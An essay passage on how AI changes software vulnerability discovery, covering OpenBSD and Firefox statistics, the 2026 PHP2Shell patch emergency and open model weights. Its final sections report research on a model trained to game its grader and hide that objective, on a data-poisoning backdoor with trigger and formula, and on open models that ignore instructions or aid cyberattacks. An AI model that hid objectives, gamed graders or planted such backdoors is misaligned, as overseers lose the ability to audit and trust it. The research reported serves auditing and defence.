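Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested Rescorla's result on better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority and its whole history was public. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years from May 1998 and traced each of 140 flaws to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period.

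Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model that fitted the data, the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the old flaws, which implies about 129 in total, with 42 still to find.

A method that biologists use to count frogs gives a rough check. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) suggests applying such methods to software. The biologist removes all the frogs caught in one hunt, then hunts again for the same length of time. If the first hunt catches 58 and the second 28, each catches about 52 per cent of the frogs present, so the pond held about 112 at first and about 26 remain. Both calculations suggest that defenders had found most of the flaws.

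But both depend on people searching equally hard throughout, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure whether they did. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of flaws fixed in Mozilla's software and in the web server Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of people committing fixes. A drop in reports may therefore mean only that fewer people were working. The size of OpenBSD's decline also depended on the data. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but according to a later note on the paper, readers should use the 2006 figures instead. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 must have entered OpenBSD in about 1999, so it was there, unreported, for most of the study.

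Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. The number of known flaws per million lines of code fell in both, but newly written code was not reliably safer than older code. Part of the decline must be an illusion, because researchers can count only known flaws, and people have had the least time to find those in the newest versions. The longest-lived Firefox flaw in the data lasted 3,136 days, or about eight and a half years, but the data covered only nine years. Willison (2026) reports that AI helped Mozilla find a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old flaw in 2026. The study had counted neither, although both were in Firefox throughout the period it covered.

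### A leaking ship

When Rescorla announced his paper on the Bugtraq mailing list, Daniel Whelan replied with a story about a man on a sinking ship. The man bails for a while, sees that the water level hasn't changed, and decides to trim the sails instead, though his bailing had been keeping the ship afloat. Rescorla had looked at single versions, which gain no new bugs, but most people use programs that keep changing.

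Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Each year its developers remove a share *r* of them, and new code adds *I* more. The number of flaws then moves towards *I*/*r*, wherever it started. If *r* is 25 per cent, a flaw lasts four years on average, which is about the average that studies of open code found before AI review.

| Share removed each year | New flaws each year | Flaws after 1 year | After 3 years | Settles at |
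|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 250 | 750 | 563 | 500 |
| 50% for one year, then 25% | 250 | 750 | 859 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 750 | 1,250 | 1,438 | 1,500 |
| 25% | 125 | 875 | 711 | 500 |

If AI doubles the rate of removal and nothing else changes, the number of flaws in a program eventually halves. If AI also triples the number of new flaws, the program ends up with 1.5 times as many flaws as it had before anyone used AI. A single large sweep has no lasting effect, because new flaws gradually replace the old ones.

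The number of *fixes* follows a different path, which matters because projects publish their fixes. In the second row, developers fix 500 flaws in the first year, 375 in the second and about 310 in the third. Eventually they fix 250 a year, the same number as before AI, although the program now has half as many flaws. In the fifth row, the number of fixes climbs from 500 towards 750. Successful AI review should therefore produce a sharp rise in fixes followed by a long decline. A count that stays high or keeps rising suggests that new flaws are arriving quickly or that searchers keep getting better.

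### Firefox after the big sweep

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025. In the monthly figures that Willison reproduces, the number rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April total was slightly more than that of the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. According to HEAL Security, outsiders reported 41 of the rest, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself with Mythos Preview, other AI models and fuzzing.

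In a post quoted in LWN's *Firefox* (2026), Mozilla announced that "the zero-days are numbered". It said it had found no kind of flaw that people can discover but the model can't, and that the model had found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to reveal flaws beyond human understanding, because Firefox was designed in parts that people can reason about. Attackers have benefited from bugs that machines miss but a patient expert can find in months. Mozilla expects that advantage to shrink as all bugs become cheap to find.

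Mozilla's own experience a few weeks earlier is a reason for caution. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 security flaws in Firefox, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). If Opus had then stopped finding flaws, Mozilla might have concluded that few were left, when the code still contained at least 271. A reader on LWN objected that nobody had run the two models under the same conditions. Mozilla had also greatly improved its methods in the meantime, so the better model doesn't explain the whole increase.

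Later releases don't show a clear decline in flaws found. In July, three months after the sweep, Mozilla (2026) credited several outsiders with finding serious flaws in Firefox 153, including ways to escape the sandbox meant to contain an attack. In August, it credited an OpenAI researcher with finding serious memory errors in Firefox 154. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws. OpenAI's tools helped to find them, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

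If AI review were depleting the dangerous flaws first, later ones should be less severe. But the severity ratings in Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) are almost the same as April's.

| | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, fixed in Firefox 150 | 180 (66%) | 80 (30%) | 11 (4%) |
| 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159 | 108 (65%) | 52 (31%) | 7 (4%) |

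The totals are harder to compare. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found under one CVE number and now gives each its own, so the number of CVEs would have risen even if nothing else had changed. Mozilla also began releasing new versions more often. It released five in the ten weeks up to 27 October, so each contained about two weeks' work, whereas Firefox 154 had come four weeks after Firefox 153.

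Even so, 167 fixes in one version are far more than Mozilla made in a typical month of 2025. Some of the flaws may be new, and others may be old ones that Mythos Preview missed. Mozilla may also have moved on to code it hadn't searched before. In May its engineers were concentrating on particular parts of Firefox and assumed that hidden flaws remained, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*. If Mozilla published when each flaw had entered the code, outsiders could tell new flaws from old ones. Continuing to find 15-year-old flaws would mean that the old code still had many left, while a growing share of recent ones would suggest that the search had cleared most of the old flaws and that new code was now the main source.

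### curl and Linux

The best sign that severe flaws can run out comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that security reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and that they were better than ever. Yet Willison quotes him as saying that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years was of low or medium severity. The last high-severity one dated from October 2023. A project that gets several times as many good reports and still no severe flaws probably has few that current methods can find. AI can't be the whole explanation, because severe flaws had become rare before AI reports were any good.

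Linux is further from that point. According to Willy Tarreau, the extra reports to the kernel's security list in 2025 were all worthless AI output, but most of the far larger number in early 2026 were correct. The number of CVEs in each kernel release is a poor guide to how many dangerous flaws remain, because since 2024 the developers have assigned a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security.

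The duplicate bug reports that Tarreau now sees every day are more informative. If the kernel had an endless supply of equally findable flaws, two people working independently would rarely report the same one.

### An empty pond or a small net?

Biologists have a second way to count frogs, which uses such duplicates. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked frogs turn up in the next catch. Geer gives the formula. If the catches are *n*₁ and *n*₂, and *m* frogs are in both, the pond holds about

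(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Suppose one AI model finds 50 flaws in a program, another finds 40, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is 99. The two models have found 70 different flaws between them, so about 29 remain. Maintainers who already scan their code with several models could make this calculation from the results they already have.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. If the program has another 200 flaws that neither model can recognise, the estimate is still 99. It covers only the flaws that models of this kind can find, and it is too low even for those if both models favour the same easy ones. A falling number of reports is also unreliable, because a model will stop finding new flaws whether the code is clean or the model has reached its limit. Only a different method, such as a newer model or a human expert,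 can show which is true.

An estimate of what current models can find is still useful to defenders, because many attackers use the same models. Fixing those flaws protects a program until a better model arrives. Whoever gets that model first then has the advantage, which is the reason for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### New flaws from AI-written code

AI also writes much of the new code, and it may be adding flaws faster than AI review removes them. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) describes the programs that people create on demand with AI as "generally filled with vulnerabilities". Schneier blames both the models, which learned from a lot of insecure code, and the users, who often don't understand security. This is his expert judgement, and he gives no measured rate. He adds that the models are improving.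 Two of the main unknowns he lists are how well AI will learn to write secure code and how plentiful flaws are.

The amount of code matters as much as its quality. In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) roughly estimated that 100 billion new lines of code a year, at 40 flaws per thousand lines, would contain four billion flaws of all kinds. Only a small share of these are vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter counted 0.0066 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines in OpenBSD. Even if all the world's new code had a rate that low, it would add about 660,000 vulnerabilities a year, 17 times the number of candidates on Anthropic's dashboard in November 2026. This supports Errata Security's view that people can clean up particular programs but not all the code in the world.

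Suppose that, in the invented example, AI triples the amount of new code and makes mistakes as often as the people it replaces, so that 750 new flaws arrive each year. The developers would have to stop two-thirds of these before release to get down to 500 flaws while removing half of the flaws each year. The best model in Semgrep's test found 38 per cent of the known flaws of one type in a single run. If a scan before release caught that share, the program would settle at about 930 flaws, only slightly fewer than before AI. Repeated scans with different models should catch more.

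But more code doesn't always mean proportionally more flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between how many lines a version of OpenBSD had changed and how many flaws it introduced. The version with the most flaws for its size had added encryption software, which people probably searched harder because security depended on it. Flaws in many AI-written programs will also matter much less. According to Schneier on Security, an attacker generally can't get a copy of a tool made for private use, and a tool's flaws don't last long if its owner soon deletes it. The danger is greater when such code stays on a network for years or ends up in a shared library.

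### Preventing whole classes of flaw

Developers can also reduce new flaws by writing in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which blocks most errors in which a program uses the wrong part of memory. At least a quarter of the Firefox flaws that Shi and colleagues could classify were memory errors. The share varies between projects. In *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small informal analysis, memory errors caused a minority of OpenBSD's security bugs. Their share was less than half of what Microsoft and Mozilla had reported for their own software.

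Readers on LWN disagreed about whether AI makes these languages less important. One asked whether it might become acceptable to write in C, an older language without such protection, if AI checks the code. Another replied that safe languages now matter more, because AI will shorten the time between the release of flawed code and the first attack on it. Tarreau pointed out that AI also finds complicated logic errors, which no language rules out, and that strict languages can force programmers into awkward designs with more of these errors. This limits what safe languages can achieve, but they still help against faster attacks, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that never enters the code.

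In the last row of the table, half of a program's new flaws are memory errors, and a memory-safe language prevents them all. The program would end up with 500 flaws, the same number as if AI doubled the rate of removal. It would reach that number more slowly, because flaws in the old code remain until somebody finds them. But its developers would eventually have 125 flaws to fix each year instead of 250.

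## Who fixes the flaws, and how fast?

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to agree on a repair and install it on every machine that needs it. An emergency in October 2026 involving PHP, the open-source programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, showed how long both can take. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024. They released a fix ten weeks after researchers using AI showed how attackers could exploit the flaw. Twelve hours after the release, only about one installation in 800 had the fix.

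### From a report to an installed fix

Maintainers first sort the reports and discard the worthless ones (triage). They then confirm the flaw, write a fix, review it and release it. Companies that build the code into their products repackage the new version, and the owners of each machine install it.

AI has sped up the early steps of handling security reports. The PHP security team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service for approved defenders, to spot reports that reach the same flaw by different routes, suggest which to read first, and check whether an attack would do what the report claims (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). A person still decides whether each report is right, sets the severity, and writes or reviews every patch.

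Models can draft patches too, as they do for Discourse. A draft helps most when the right repair is obvious, like adding a missing size check, and less when every possible repair would break something, because somebody has to decide which users the break will affect.

The later steps involve less reading of code, and AI has helped less with them. GitHub's queue for reviewing advisories has grown so long that some projects wait weeks for a CVE number, although PHP assigns its own. Repackaging can take even longer. A paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, summarised in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), points out that when an application is built from many open-source components, each needs its own patch and release, in sequence. If four projects depend on one another in a chain and each takes a week, users of the last one wait four weeks.

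Installation is often the slowest step. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the PHP release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had arrived. Some also had to wait for the patch for their type of software and then test it, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026).

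### How many reports lead to fixes?

Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or didn't describe a vulnerability. About seven in eight of these reports led to no CVE. The team still had a backlog. Daubois writes that a crash the team can't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug does to confirm.

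GitHub and Microsoft tested a way to spare maintainers this work. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), they reduced thousands of unchecked AI findings to 99 verified reports, which they shared privately with six open-source projects. Assuming there were at least 2,000 findings, fewer than one in 20 became a report. The projects received an average of 16.5 reports each, which a small team might manage, though it would still have to repair the flaws.

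According to press reports, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026, and the projects had patched 97 of them (6 per cent). The share is low partly because many of the findings were only weeks old. If Anthropic sent its reports at a steady rate over six weeks, and maintainers were equally likely to fix an open report on any given day, the average repair time would be about 11 months. If the reports all went out in the last two weeks, it would be less than four months. Both estimates are probably too high, because few teams can release a fix in the first few days.

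### More reports for the same people

AI-generated reports of flaws were a burden even before they became accurate. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg stopped paying people who reported flaws in curl, because worthless AI reports had overwhelmed the project (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). The number of reports kept growing after the payments ended, even as their quality improved greatly.

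Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. If the team could answer 30 a month (an invented figure), the backlog would grow by 40 a month. After a year it would reach 480 messages, and a new one would wait 16 months for an answer.

Governments and companies have offered help. Poireault lists five industry projects announced within about two months in 2026, including Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, and Lightwell, a $5 billion effort by IBM and Red Hat. The American government launched Gold Eagle, meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Not all of this will reach maintainers. Red Hat says Lightwell's purpose is to meet the needs of its own business customers, and a fix that goes only to them doesn't protect anyone else. Buyers of AI tools have run into the same shortage. Quincy Castro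 of the security company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix".

Funding is also very uneven. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers, took in $2.4 million. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the PHP Foundation, which pays for part of PHP's development, has one full-time staff member. The foundation also pays contractors. Daubois asks readers for sponsorship three times in one post. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argues that corporations should contribute people as well as money. PHP's experience supports this, because by the summer of 2026 its team had some of the best AI tools but few developers who knew the core of the language well enough to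 repair it.

### A known flaw that nobody could agree how to fix

The two PHP flaws, which security firms nicknamed PHP2Shell, affect every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012. The security firm Wiz says the underlying mistakes are decades old.

One flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request from a browser may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker without an account could use this to take over a server running a common set-up of PHP with the Apache web server. In the other flaw, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then misuse. Both flaws were in code that handles nearly every request, which made them dangerous and hard to repair.

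The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the first flaw stayed open for so long. In 2024 the French firm Quarkslab did PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the memory problem. The team suspected it might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it.

The team worked out several possible fixes. Some would have broken existing programs, some would have created new ways to crash a server, and some would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. It says the team is now moving to majority decisions.

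In this case somebody had read the code and noticed the problem, but Linus's law still failed because nobody found the fix obvious.

AI helped show that the danger was real. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits others with the decisive reports. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August its researcher reported a working attack based on the 2024 problem, and OpenAI reported the same cause that day. Wiz followed with a report on 24 August, and OpenAI sent further ways to attack the flaw on 18 September. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that exploiting the flaws took a chain of steps at the limit of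 what people could do in practice, and that AI had made this substantially easier.

### Ten weeks of preparation

From 11 August, everyone at the Foundation who worked on security made the repair their top priority. OpenAI and Wiz helped organise the disclosure. The public release was due on 22 October. Whittaker explains that the plan was to get the fix to the biggest web hosts before then, because they could protect the most sites. Distributors also received it early so that their users could update at once.

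Attackers tried to exploit the flaws before that date. One of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attacks recorded an attempt on 17 October. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) adds that more attempts came from different addresses early on 21 October, which suggests that more than one group knew about the flaws. Amazon couldn't say whether the attackers had found the flaws themselves or learned of them from a leak.

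The secret began to come out on the afternoon of 20 October, when the flaws' CVE numbers started circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies spread even after the company deleted it. Early the next day, Chainguard published ready-to-run packages that contained the fix. The Foundation said any attacker could now study the fix in binary form while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's questions.

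The Foundation brought the release forward by a day but couldn't publish it immediately, because people were still packaging the fix. One of them was a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). PHP released the new versions at 13:40 UTC on 21 October.

### Sites offline and servers under attack

Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline that day, including those of some Dutch and Finnish agencies. The Internet Archive also went offline, and government services in Britain and Japan were disrupted. Most owners shut their sites down as a precaution, because the official advice was to patch immediately or go offline.

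Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of sites, had begun blocking attacks at 3:02 UTC, more than ten hours before the release. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the company had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet succeeded. But one start-up owner claimed that hackers had stolen his company's source code, according to Forlini.

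Later evidence confirmed that attacks could work, but not that they worked widely. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a decoy server, run by Adel Karimi of Perplexity, that attackers took control of 35 times. Karimi said he had set it up to make the attack easy. A Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October, and the busiest hour so far was that morning. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, but kept the exploit private.

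Reports of actual victims call for more caution. Palo Alto Networks blamed PHP2Shell for an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the claim two days later. On 28 October, Corvin reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and a network linked to the American government. On 30 October, Whittaker still saw no wave of mass break-ins. He credited the advance work with the big hosts, and also luck, since the flaws were so hard to exploit.

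### How fast did servers get the fix?

The security company Qualys estimated that 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13 per cent, had the fix within 12 hours. Twelve hours is very early to judge, and the figure may understate how many websites were protected. One installation at a large host can serve many sites, and services such as Cloudflare can block many attacks before they reach an unpatched server. Distributors such as Ubuntu also often add the fix to the version they already supply instead of moving users to a new one, so a count based on PHP's version numbers would miss some patched servers.

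Many servers will probably stay vulnerable for a long time. VirusTotal, a service for analysing online threats, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 revealed a version that PHP's developers no longer repair, and only 85,000 revealed one of the latest versions available before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. On 26 October the American government's cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies three days to fix theirs. The same day, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a third, related flaw that would not get an emergency patch, so owners who had just updated would have to update again.

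### Was openness to blame?

Openness may have helped the attackers who struck on 17 October. Having PHP's source probably saved them time if they found the flaws themselves, but closed code would have been no protection if somebody leaked the details.

It also helped the defenders, but less than it first appears. The Foundation arranged the audits by Quarkslab and Calif, and a closed vendor could have hired both firms and shown them its private code. Wiz is a better example of Linus's law, because it found the problem independently. Its report arrived 13 days after the first two, so it didn't speed up the discovery, though the Foundation says it helped show how serious the flaw was.

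The leaks of 20 and 21 October had more to do with how PHP reaches its users than with its code being public. The Foundation can't install anything on other people's servers, so it had to trust many companies with the fix in advance. A vendor that updates its customers directly needs to tell far fewer people. Having to share fixes this widely is a drawback of decentralised distribution, which is common in open source, and it would remain even if nobody could read the code. Chainguard's packages gave attackers a binary to study, just as a Microsoft update does.

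Most of the documented harm came from delays in installing the fix. Owners took their sites offline because they couldn't update them quickly enough. Attacks increased soon after the fix was released. Closed code would have given little protection at that point, because AI agents can find a repaired flaw by comparing the binaries from before and after the fix. If every server had updated itself on 21 October, most of those attacks would have failed and few sites would have had to shut down.

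### Who can deliver a fix?

| Who is responsible | How long the fix takes | How users get it |
|---|---|---|
| A web service that runs its own software, such as Discourse | Depends on its own staff | The company updates every forum it hosts within hours |
| A company with paid staff, such as Google with Chrome | A median of 16 to 26 days for outside reports that named an AI finder | Automatic updates |
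| A project with few paid staff, such as PHP | 71 days from the first working attack, and about two years from the first signs | Hosts, distributors and individual owners each install it |
| The maker of an old router or storage device | Often there is no fix | Usually nobody installs it |

PHP's flaws were unusually hard to repair, so 71 days is not typical of similar projects. The last column matters more, because even a perfect fix on 11 August would have reached servers just as slowly.

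Neither speed depends directly on whether the code is open, since Discourse's code and most of Chrome's are public. Vendors of closed software can have plenty of staff to write fixes. Krebs's site reported shortly before the PHP emergency that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws. But businesses that use closed software often postpone updates too.

Devices are the worst case. Sanabria, a security specialist, notes that 12-year-old routers, network storage and many office appliances contain PHP. He considers them low-risk as long as strangers can't reach them over the internet. When a device is exposed and its maker no longer supports it, attackers can learn about the flaw from a published fix, but the owner can only disconnect the device or replace it.

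### When more reports don't mean more fixes

Public code attracts reports, but a report protects users only after somebody fixes the flaw. Suppose a program has 200 flaws and gains no new ones. Each year, attackers find a tenth of the remaining flaws if they have the source and a twentieth if they don't, so the source advantage is 2. Staff and volunteers report 80 flaws a year if the code is open, while staff alone find 30 if it is closed.

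| Flaws the team can fix each year | Code | Flaws left after two years | Flaws attackers find in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Open | 160 | 16 |
| 20 | Closed | 160 | 8 |
| 100 | Open | 40 | 4 |
| 100 | Closed | 140 | 7 |

For the team that can fix only 20 flaws a year, publishing the code doubles the number that attackers find and removes none. The team that can fix 100 is better off with open code by the third year, but the first two years are more dangerous. Attackers find 32 flaws in its open code during that time, compared with 18 or 19 if the code were closed.

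The overloaded team may do even worse than the table suggests. Sorting the extra reports takes time from the people who write fixes, so the team may complete fewer than 20 fixes. The secret reports waiting in its queue can also leak.

A good enough report can, however, increase the number of flaws a team is able to fix. The PHP problem had no agreed fix for about two years. Once Calif and OpenAI had shown that attackers could exploit it, the Foundation put several people on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. PHP's other reports had to wait while they worked on it, and few projects could respond this way to every serious report.

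## Does the argument carry over to open model weights?

The argument for openness carries over to AI models only where the people running a model want its faults fixed. PHP's fix protected a website once the owner installed it, and owners wanted to install it. Outsiders can download and study an open-weight model, and they do find faults. If a fault harms the people who run the model, publishing the weights helps them much as publishing code does. But the main worry about the most capable models is that somebody will use a copy to break into computers or make a biological weapon, and that person will not install a fix that prevents it.

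Releasing a model's weights might still favour defenders for a different reason, because they can use the free model to search their own code for flaws. Attackers can use it too, and they may have had nothing as good before the release. In 2026, defenders with early access to the best closed models were roughly half a year ahead, but they found far more flaws in that time than they fixed.

### Weights are not source code

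A model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Nobody writes them, and no single number corresponds to a missing size check that a reader could spot. Weights are more like a binary than source code, but they are even harder to read, because a decompiler can turn a binary back into something like the programmer's instructions and nothing comparable exists for a large model. The nearest thing to a model's source is its training data and training programs, which most companies that release weights keep private, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published their data along with their models for *Deep Ignorance*.

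| | Open-source code | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | The instructions that programmers wrote | Numbers, and only rarely the training data |
| How they find faults | By reading the code and testing the program | Mostly by testing the model |
| How they repair a fault | By changing the faulty lines | By training the model further, which may only cover the fault up |
| Who has to install the repair | The likely victim | The victim if the fault harms users, but the attacker if the worry is misuse |
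| What an old copy is good for | Little, unless a likely victim still runs it | Misuse, for as long as somebody keeps it |

The last row matters most. An attacker can study an old version of PHP on his own laptop, but he can only do harm with its flaws if a victim's server runs it. With an open model, he can use his own copy to do harm. According to AISI, developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. A closed model is more like a web service such as Discourse, whose owner can change it for everyone within hours.

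Outsiders can try to repair a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They can't be as sure that they have removed a fault as a programmer who deletes a faulty line of code. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities in place. A little more training then revives them.

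### What auditors find

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the best-known test of how much access helps auditors, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated grader that scores answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the grader supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

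This is suggestive, but only one team worked without access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which open-weight releases typically leave out. That data included documents describing the grader's errors, so a team that searched it well could find something close to the answer. The experiment therefore supports publishing weights *and* data, but is weaker evidence for publishing weights alone.

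Outsiders have since tested many released models. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, and that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests. The non-profit SaferAI gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, tasks in hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them.

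Testers could have learned most of this by paying to use the model over the internet. They need the weights to study a model's internals or to see what it can do after an attacker has retrained it, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on such access. But the larger difference from code is that nobody can respond to SaferAI's test by adding refusals to the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded, whereas anybody who reports a missing check in PHP can expect a patch.

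### A backdoor in harmless-looking data

Full access may not be enough either. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes one created from training data that looked harmless and had almost no effect when tested separately.

Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses containing nothing but numbers, so the lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists, and it never answered in German. Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned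 Michael and to none that didn't.

Adding clean data would normally be expected to dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues explain the opposite result with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a number sequence, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly settles on the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name and without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their formula, the share of the trait that the name triggers is

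1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and *q* at 1, the 5,000 poisoned lists pass on 3 per cent of the trait by themselves and 76 per cent with 100,000 clean lists. They chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so the close match with the experiment doesn't prove the explanation.

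The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. This time the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the marking program. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers (ones another AI model judged harmful) to 6.7 per cent of general questions under that instruction, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When honest answers under a normal instruction made up four-fifths of the examples, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. Under the normal instruction it stayed at 4.5 per cent, so an auditor who used only that instruction would not have noticed the change.

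Code reviewers had a similar problem with the old OpenBSD flaw, which came from two mistakes, but both were visible in the code. To find a backdoor by testing a model, an auditor has to guess the trigger. Trying 5,000 first names would take little computation, but a trigger of three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have a trillion possible combinations. Guesses close to the trigger may help. When given an instruction that only resembled the one in the cheating examples, the trained model still gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained model.

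These were small models, and the researchers designed the poison themselves. The German backdoor needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, and with enough of them another small model, Google's Gemma-3-4b, learned it without any clean data. The study also supports openness, because the researchers could retrain both models as they liked. A company that runs a downloaded model would want to know if it had a backdoor, and would replace it if it did. So the old argument still holds for this kind of fault, but AI has not made weights nearly as easy to check as code.

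### When the user is the attacker

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that for some future models the risks of release could outweigh the benefits, because anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. It suggested that developers could get some of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that open models should be judged by the risk they add beyond what the same people could do with a search engine or a closed model, after allowing for existing defences, and not by everything people could do with them. It argued that the research of the time was too thin to show how large this added risk was for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the NTIA, an American government agency, took a similar view. It advised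 against restricting open weights for the moment, but recommended that the government watch for signs of danger.

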